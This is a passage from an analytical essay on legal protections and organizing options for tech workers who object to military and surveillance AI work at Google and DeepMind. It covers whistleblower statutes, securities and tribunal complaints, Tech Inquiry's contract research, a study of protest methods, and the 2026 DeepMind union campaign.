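*Breaking the Code of Silence* (Ozoma and De Angelis, 2026) explains that California's Silenced No More Act bars employers from using confidentiality or non-disparagement clauses to stop workers from disclosing harassment, discrimination or retaliation. Ifeoma Ozoma, who co-sponsored the Act, had spoken publicly about discrimination at Pinterest. The wording the Act requires in some contracts also mentions other conduct that the worker has reason to believe is unlawful. None of this covers disclosures about a lawful surveillance system. Ozoma adds that no federal protection is as broad, and that federal labour agencies have become much weaker because the administration dismissed many of their lawyers.

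California's AI law SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars the companies it covers from retaliating against a "covered employee". Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a law firm, explains the term as someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing certain safety risks, so most engineers who build products would not qualify. The employee must also be reporting either a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law itself. *How California's New AI Law Protects Whistleblowers* (Booth, 2025) gives the threshold for danger as a risk to 50 lives or $1 billion in damage. The law protects reports to recipients including the state attorney general, federal authorities and people inside the company with the power to act, but not disclosures to journalists. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity of the federal government, so it would be of little use to anyone objecting to a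 programme like Maven.

SB 53 provides substantial protections for the few people it covers. The largest developers must set up an anonymous internal channel, and Greenberg Traurig (2025), another law firm, notes that they must send monthly updates on the investigation to the person who made the report. An employee who wins a case can recover legal fees. Luskin (2025) called the law a step forward for requiring such channels and for making companies post employees' rights in the workplace, but concluded that its whistleblower provisions fall short overall.

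In the EU, the engineer would need to point to a breach of EU law in an area the Whistleblower Directive covers, such as product safety or data protection. Under the Directive, conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule also counts as a breach, even if it is not strictly illegal. She could report to her employer or the authorities. She could normally go to the press only if the authorities had failed to act in time, or if there was an imminent danger to the public or a serious risk of retaliation.

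Since 2 August 2026 the Directive has also covered breaches of the EU AI Act, which bans some surveillance practices outright, such as building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting images from the internet. If the engineer's system did that, she could report it under the Directive. However, the AI Act does not apply to systems built exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, which tech workers have protested against most.

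### The federal bill

Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act with senators from both parties in May 2025. LegisLetter's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a summary updated in June 2026, still listed the bill as in committee. By early August, the law firm Steptoe (2026) listed only one of the selected AI bills it tracks as enacted, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which covers intimate images published without consent. The whistleblower bill appears not to have become law by December 2026.

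It would cover many more people than SB 53 and protect workers who took a warning to Congress, the Justice Department or a manager. A worker who suffered retaliation could get the job back with double the lost pay. It would protect reports of more than illegal conduct, including a company's failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. The engineer might be able to argue that her surveillance system posed such a danger, but she would still have no protection for refusing to build it or for speaking to a reporter.

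*The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026), an analysis for AIWI, finds that the bill of the same name already does most of what a strong whistleblower law should. It calls on Congress to close several gaps, including the lack of protection for outside evaluators whom companies hire to test their models and for employees who report breaches of state AI law. The second gap is awkward because states like California have done more than Congress to regulate AI companies.

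### A broken promise as a securities complaint

In August 2025 a former Google employee filed a confidential complaint with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The Washington Post's *Google helped Israeli military contractor with AI, whistleblower alleges* (2026) described the complaint and the internal documents attached to it. In July 2024 someone with an Israel Defense Forces email address had asked Google's cloud support staff to help make the company's Gemini model more reliable at identifying drones, armoured vehicles and soldiers in aerial video. The staff offered suggestions and ran internal tests. The name on the request matched an employee of CloudEx, which the complaint describes as a contractor to the Israeli military.

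At the time, Google's AI Principles still included the pledges on weapons and surveillance. It is not illegal for a company to break its own ethical principles, and the SEC does not enforce them. The former employee therefore argued that Google had misled investors by repeating the principles in its federal filings. This argument turns an ethical objection into a report of possible securities fraud, which American law protects.

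Google denies breaking its principles. It says it answered a general question with standard help-desk information, and that the account spent less than a couple of hundred dollars a month on AI products, too little for any "meaningful" use. The second point is not very convincing, because The Post found that Google's video tracking service costs 15 cents a minute after the first 1,000 free minutes. At that price, $200 would buy another 22 hours of video a month, although Gemini may have cost more. But the small sums are a problem for the complaint, since securities law deals with facts that would matter to a reasonable investor. The complaint also alleges that the footage came from Gaza, which the documents do not establish.

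The SEC has not said whether it is investigating. Even if the complaint succeeds, others may find it hard to file similar ones, because Google has since dropped the pledges at issue, which leaves its employees with fewer possible violations to report.

### The DeepMind engineer's claim

The EU Directive does not cover Britain, which has its own whistleblower law. *AI engineer says Google unfairly sacked him after he protested* (Robert Booth, 2026) reported that an engineer at Google DeepMind in London was taking the company to an employment tribunal. The engineer had distributed flyers saying that Google provided military AI to "forces committing genocide", emailed colleagues about the dropped pledges and urged them to unionise. Computer Weekly's *Google AI engineer claims dismissal for opposing tech sales to Israel* reported that human resources staff "actively discouraged" such messages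 before the engineer left in September 2025. Google says the engineer's account is inaccurate. After meetings with a manager, the company concluded that the engineer had resigned, which the engineer denies.

The claim is for unfair dismissal, whistleblowing detriment and discrimination on grounds of belief. Foxglove's *Google facing court for retaliation against Gaza whistleblower* (2026), a campaign group's statement, says the whistleblowing part rests on the engineer's argument that Google was failing to meet a legal obligation to prevent genocide. British law requires only a reasonable belief that someone is breaking a legal obligation. But the duty to prevent genocide falls mainly on states, so the tribunal may doubt that it binds Google. It is also unclear whether a flyer for colleagues counts as a disclosure to an employer, which British law readily protects.

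The belief claim is closer to what Poulson means by conscientious objection. The engineer says Google discriminated against them for believing that no one should be complicit in war crimes. British equality law protects some philosophical beliefs as well as religious ones, and the engineer would not have to show that Google broke any law on weapons. But Google could answer that it objected to how the engineer expressed the belief, and it says it does not dismiss people for expressing opinions in line with company policy.

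American protesters have also turned to discrimination law. In September 2025 a federal judge in California let former employees whom Google had dismissed after protests in 2024 pursue a retaliation claim under the Civil Rights Act. They allege that Google punished them for opposing discrimination against Palestinian, Arab and Muslim workers, according to HR Dive. The judge dismissed at least some of their state-law claims. In July 2026 a judge in New York allowed part of a similar suit to proceed, according to Reason's *Retaliation Lawsuit Against Google by Ex-Employee Who Engaged in Anti-Israel Protests* (2026). These are early rulings, and they would not help someone who objected only to what Google sells to an army.

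### Trade secrets and security

Employers have good reasons to resist protection for people who talk to the press. A trade secret loses its legal protection once it is public, and no court can undo the disclosure. Details of a security system or an AI model could help criminals or foreign governments. An engineer who sees only part of a project, as Poulson says most do, may misjudge it. Regulators can examine the same evidence in confidence. American trade secrets law already reflects this reasoning. Since 2016 it has given immunity to people who disclose a secret in confidence to the government or a lawyer in order to report a suspected violation of the law, but not to people who disclose it to a reporter.

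The Signals Network's *Big Tech Accountability Depends on Better Protection for Whistleblowers* (2024) argues, on the opposing side, that companies use trade secrecy and non-disclosure agreements so broadly that regulators often do not know what to look for. The blood-testing company Theranos used such agreements to threaten two employees who exposed its fraud. The Signals Network wants limits on enforcing these agreements and strong protection for disclosures to the media.

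Dragonfly is a better argument than Theranos for protecting disclosures to the press. Theranos is a convincing example of abuse, but it involved fraud, which a regulator could have pursued. Censoring search results in China does not seem to have broken any American law, so no agency had an obvious reason to investigate Dragonfly, and it took press coverage to reopen Google's own privacy review. The EU's approach of going to the authorities first and the press later would not have helped, because there was probably no breach to report.

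A protected channel to Congress for serious human rights concerns, whether or not anyone had broken the law, would answer much of the employers' objection, since legislators can take evidence in confidence. It would also fit what Poulson did in September 2018. The federal AI bill comes closest, but it covers dangers to public safety, public health and national security, and a court might not count the censorship of people in another country as any of these.

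## Organizing, Tech Inquiry and whether protest has worked

The law does little for an engineer who objects alone. Within months of leaving Google, Poulson was looking beyond individual protest. In September 2018 he thought the proper response to a serious ethical disagreement was to resign. By December, when Taghabon interviewed him, he was volunteering with the Tech Workers Coalition, a network that helps tech workers organize. He now described handing in his notice as "one way to get a bit more bargaining power internally", and said he went public after managers stonewalled him.

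On 1 November 2018, more than 20,000 Google employees in 50 offices walked out over the company's handling of sexual harassment, including a $90 million payout to a man against whom Google had upheld a complaint. Management promised to end forced arbitration but, according to Poulson, would not do so for existing cases. He expected staff to learn from such responses that they were in "a power struggle, not just a debate".

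He acknowledged that the people who walked out had not risked their jobs. Their dispute was also about working conditions, which a company can improve without giving up a customer. The walkout is therefore weak evidence that staff could stop a product or a military contract in the same way.

### Organizing and its limits

In a later interview, Poulson called organizing "one of the more sustainable paths" and said it builds power. He also valued that it lets people get information to the press anonymously. This matters because the law protects so few disclosures. But anonymity also has a drawback, since his own letter to the Senate was useful partly because he signed it.

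Poulson criticized senior colleagues who talked about "change from the inside". He said those he knew were doing nothing close to organizing and used the phrase to excuse their inaction. He called this a bad-faith use of the idea but did not reject the idea itself.

A more sincere attempt by Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, also failed in 2026. In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, he describes writing a 25-page proposal with contract language and oversight mechanisms for military work and sending it to Demis Hassabis. Hassabis passed it to senior policy staff, who never got back to Turner. Turner also hoped that Jeff Dean, the executive who had met Poulson in 2018, would threaten to leave. Google signed the deal anyway, and Turner found out from a group chat. He left on 9 June.

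Turner guesses that Dean made no threat, because the contract contains no binding limits. The inference is weak, since Google might have signed the same terms anyway. The unanswered proposal is better evidence that his access gave him little influence. Turner concludes that society needs binding contracts, independent auditors and eventually legislation, because it can't rely on well-placed people to stand firm.

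Poulson also had a reservation about unions, which he said often represent the interests of workers, and these can differ dramatically from the public's. He therefore wants coalitions that include independent civil society organisations. Petitions at Google in 2026 give his view some support. TechSpot's *Over 4,500 Google workers demand layoff protections* describes a petition with more than four times as many signatures as the letter against military use of Google's AI, which had about a thousand in early May. Fear of signing the letter, rather than indifference to its subject, may explain some of the gap.

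### Why Tech Inquiry turned to research

Poulson formed Tech Inquiry in the summer of 2019 with four others, according to IOL. They were Irene Knapp and Laura Nolan, who had also dissented at Google; Liz O'Sullivan, who campaigned against surveillance; and Shauna Gordon-McKeon, a technology consultant. Nolan had left Google over Maven, and O'Sullivan had left Clarifai over its drone work. Both later played significant roles in the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which seeks a ban on lethal autonomous weapons.

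Tech Inquiry began by supporting dissenters. Mozilla's *Breaking Down Barriers in Tech Whistleblowing*, the programme page for a workshop Poulson led with people from Amnesty Tech and Foxglove, describes its aim as helping tech workers contribute to human rights projects and speak up about ethical breaches. The workshop's questions included how whistleblowers could find work again. Poulson said that for the first year to year and a half, the group concentrated on talking to journalists and raising awareness.

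Poulson's meetings with senior officials helped change Tech Inquiry's direction. He found that the officials were less concerned with human rights than with keeping tech companies close to the military. He also learned how many organizations managed that relationship, including In-Q-Tel, which invests in technology for American intelligence agencies. Few public documents explained what these organizations did, so he began filing freedom of information requests.

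Lack of money also constrained Tech Inquiry. Poulson said that serious support for dissenters takes more resources than the group had, whereas its members could do investigative work with their own labour. Most of the board came from the tech industry and wanted to avoid its influence, which presumably narrowed the choice of donors. IOL reported that Poulson worked full time without pay.

Tech Inquiry kept some ties to worker organizations. LittleSis, a database of connections between organizations, lists The Signals Network as a donor to Tech Inquiry and the Communications Workers of America (CWA), a large American union, under "services and transactions". It gives no dates or amounts, so the nature of the CWA connection is unclear. The Tech Worker Handbook's *Acknowledgments* name Poulson and a CWA organizer who helped launch the Alphabet Workers Union.

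### Following Google Cloud to the border

Poulson describes the research as fairly mechanical. Almost every day he searches government purchasing records for terms such as "artificial intelligence" or "facial recognition" to find contractors, many of them obscure. He matches each one to its website and works out its parent company, subsidiaries and investors. If something looks interesting, he requests the documents behind the contract. Tech Inquiry also built a recommendation system, similar to those that suggest films, which points researchers who know about a company like Palantir to lesser-known firms in the same business. Poulson said most of this mapping produces nothing of note.

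One of the investigations he counts as a success concerned ThunderCat Technology, a frequent contractor to US Customs and Border Protection (CBP). By his account, it went roughly as follows:

1. Tech Inquiry established that ThunderCat was buying Google Cloud.
2. It obtained the statement of work, the document that sets out what a contractor will do.
3. According to that document, ThunderCat planned to use Google Cloud's AI to process thermal images from autonomous border surveillance equipment made by Anduril, a defence company.
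4. The press covered the finding, which Poulson thought contradicted Google's public position on border work.
5. The head of Google Cloud responded with an outright denial.

A statement of work records a plan, so the denial could be accurate if ThunderCat never carried the plan out. Poulson's research had drawn public attention to the document, but only someone inside Google or CBP could have confirmed whether the denial was true. He asked what means of accountability remain, apart from employees leaking internal communications, when a company can deny what is in a public document.

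### The 2021 essay

In a September 2021 essay for the Tech Workers Coalition's newsletter, *Yes you too can return the corporate gaze*, Poulson made the case for this kind of research to other tech workers. He argued that they had been right to stop believing hackathons would change society, but that they had taken their aversion to building technology too far and had neglected to monitor the companies they were organizing against.

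His main example was a report he had published the week before. It identified little-known subcontractors on Project Maven, companies that sold people's location data, and a robotic vehicle armed with a machine gun. He had found all of it in public purchasing and lobbying records. He wrote that "essentially any motivated data scientist could have done the same research" and that, if enough people had been paying attention, the connections would have come out in days rather than months or years.

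Poulson wrote that whistleblowing has "enormous costs" and that organized research could gather much of the information that whistleblowers would otherwise have to collect, even if it used only sources that do not require anyone to break a confidentiality agreement. He also worried that too much attention to a few prominent activists can harm a movement. The remark is more persuasive because he was one of those activists himself.

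Poulson was also concerned about who was supplying journalists with data. The Center for Advanced Defense Studies, a think tank whose research had informed articles in The New York Times and BuzzFeed News, used Palantir's platform. He found that the center had also received $250,000 through a subcontract with the Defense Intelligence Agency. He wanted tech workers to build their own tools, accountable to organized labour, so that reporters would depend less on intelligence contractors.

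The argument applies best to government contracts, because governments publish many of their purchases. Searching American purchasing records would not have exposed Dragonfly or its blacklist, because Google was building the project for its own business in China. Both became public through a leak to The Intercept.

Governments can also stop publishing contract records. In October 2024 Poulson reported in his newsletter, All-Source Intelligence, that a $142 million Maven contract had silently disappeared from the public record. Three months later he reported that the US government had disabled anonymous access to billions of dollars' worth of military AI contracts. He has meanwhile widened his search, and disruption.institute's *Surveilling the Surveillance Industry* describes a collection of contracting records from more than 30 US allies.

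### What the Maven protest changed

The Maven protesters got Google out of the project, but they did not stop it. Tech Inquiry found that Microsoft had a substantial role in Maven, and the $142 million contract suggests that the Pentagon was still spending heavily on it years later. If the aim was to keep AI out of drone warfare, the protest failed. It was more successful as a matter of conscience, because Google's engineers no longer had to contribute.

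The journalist Beatrice Nolan reported that it also made Google wary of any project to help the American defence industry, and it led to the AI Principles. Their pledges on weapons and surveillance lasted six years and eight months. On 4 February 2025 Google announced new principles without them, in a post Hassabis co-wrote. He then said in an interview that "nothing's changed about our principles", which Turner points out contradicts the announcement.

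By then Google had become much less tolerant of protest. In April 2024 employees in the group No Tech for Apartheid held sit-ins at its offices over Project Nimbus, which The Nation (2025) describes as Google and Amazon's joint $1.2 billion cloud and AI contract with Israel. The Guardian reported that Google dismissed about 50 people. Some have since gone to court. The protests did not end Google's work for Israel, and in November 2026 DeepMind staff were still demanding that the company withdraw from its agreements with the Israeli military.

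### A study of tech workers' protests

The most systematic evidence on tech workers' methods comes from Abdalla (2025), in *$100,000 or the Robot Gets it! Tech Workers’ Resistance Guide*, a paper for a conference on AI, ethics and society. Abdalla searched an archive of American newspapers for articles from the 1980s to March 2025 about Google and Microsoft employees. Of the 11,859 articles found, 154 were relevant, and they described 153 actions by workers.

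Anonymous leaks and passive internal protests, such as petitions, each made up 22 percent of the actions, and lawsuits made up 16 percent. The most common cause was the work environment, including pay and employment status, at 28 percent. Pro-Palestinian and anti-war actions together accounted for 14 percent. Reported actions peaked in the late 2010s and then fell.

The fall could mean that retaliation has discouraged people or, as Abdalla acknowledges, that newspapers lost interest. Only about 40 percent of the actions also appeared in an existing database of collective action in tech.

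Abdalla also writes that successes have become rarer, but the counts do not measure success. The claim rests on examples, including the cancellation of Dragonfly. Dragonfly is a doubtful example of successful protest because the privacy team helped end the project.

In the second part of the study, current and recent employees who had taken part in such actions compared 37 possible methods. They saw four at a time and picked the most and least effective, and did the same for risk. A method's effectiveness score was the share of times they picked it as most effective minus the share of times they picked it as least effective. Riskier methods generally scored higher for effectiveness, with a correlation of 0.58.

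The ratings broadly support Poulson's preference for organizing. Building community, the category that includes organizing, ranked second for impact and carried little risk overall, though participants considered unionizing risky. Quitting ranked as the second-riskiest action and in the lower half for impact. For urgent situations, community building fell to the middle and quitting rose to about the middle. This makes Poulson's choice in August 2018 look more reasonable, since he was trying to influence a decision he thought was imminent. Participants also thought quitting in protest was much more effective than quitting quietly and only slightly riskier.

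These are activists' opinions rather than measured results, and only five people completed a full set of comparisons. Participants scored violence, a category that includes sabotage, highest for both impact and risk, but the study has no outcome data from tech companies to support the impact score. Abdalla concludes that tech activism needs a "radical flank" to make moderates look more reasonable, but concedes that the research on such groups is mixed. One study Abdalla cites found that violent flanks brought more repression.

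### The protests of 2026

Poulson does not appear to have commented publicly on the 2026 protests at Google. In mid-2025 his newsletter was covering Clearview AI's facial recognition contracts with the Border Patrol. It was also covering protests by outside groups such as Code Pink, which disrupted a military AI exhibition run by Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt.

Hendrix reported that 1,500 Google workers petitioned the company in early 2026 to drop its contracts with ICE and CBP. Turner did not think another petition would help. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, he writes that Google had already ignored a large one on the issue.

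The next campaign opposed classified AI work for the Pentagon. Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) reported on 27 April that hundreds of employees had signed a letter to Pichai. Google made a deal with the Pentagon anyway and told staff in a memo that it "proudly" worked with the American military. The letter reached about a thousand signatures, roughly a quarter as many as the Maven letter.

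Laura Nolan, Poulson's co-founder at Tech Inquiry, gave Fortune several reasons why staff have less influence than in 2018. Layoffs have weakened their position, and Google shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network after Maven, making it harder to organize. Google's rivals OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon had also accepted similar terms, while the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk for refusing. In 2018 Google could give up one contract at modest cost, but a refusal in 2026 might have put much more of its business at risk.

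DeepMind's staff in Britain then tried the method Poulson had come to prefer. Nolan (2026), in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*, reported that 98 percent of the Communication Workers Union's members at the lab backed a bid for recognition. Other employees were not included in the vote, so it is weak evidence of support across the lab. The workers wanted Google to restore its pledges on weapons and surveillance and set up an independent ethics body. They also wanted an individual right to refuse work on moral grounds, almost exactly what Poulson had argued for.

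Google declined to recognise the unions voluntarily but agreed to mediated talks, according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). The talks left staff feeling that the company was not taking them seriously. On 12 November the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the public body that can order a ballot, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), a summary of WIRED's coverage. Google says it has acted in good faith throughout. At the start of December staff were still waiting for a vote.

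The organizers have taken anonymity further than Poulson suggested. Steinhorn's sympathetic account, *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (2026), reports that they drew partly on a Serbian student movement that had no public leader. The organizers believe that the lab cannot easily replace its researchers, and that they should unionize before automation changes that.

So far, though, the clearest concession has followed a resignation. Sofia Liguori joined DeepMind in 2023 to work on electricity grids. Biddle (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that she stopped working the day after the Pentagon deal became public, using sick leave and holiday, and resigned in October. After she publicised Google's lifetime ban on disparagement, the company promised not to enforce it. By December, according to Steinhorn, Google was also considering amending existing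 contracts, which it had not offered to do a month earlier. Liguori had been part of the union effort, so it is hard to separate the effect of her resignation from that of organizing. The concession also concerned employment terms, and Google kept the military contracts she had resigned over.

A change in the law has helped the unions more directly. Stan (2026) reported in *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* that Google would let another union, Prospect, recruit on its premises because of a new right of access to workplaces.

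Even if DeepMind's staff win their ballot, they may not be able to bargain over military work. The company argues that negotiations would cover only matters such as holiday pay and hours, and it is probably right about what the law guarantees. A union recognized through the committee gains by default only the right to bargain over pay, hours and holidays. Google could decline to discuss anything else, including a right to refuse work on moral grounds, unless its staff put enough pressure on it through a strike.
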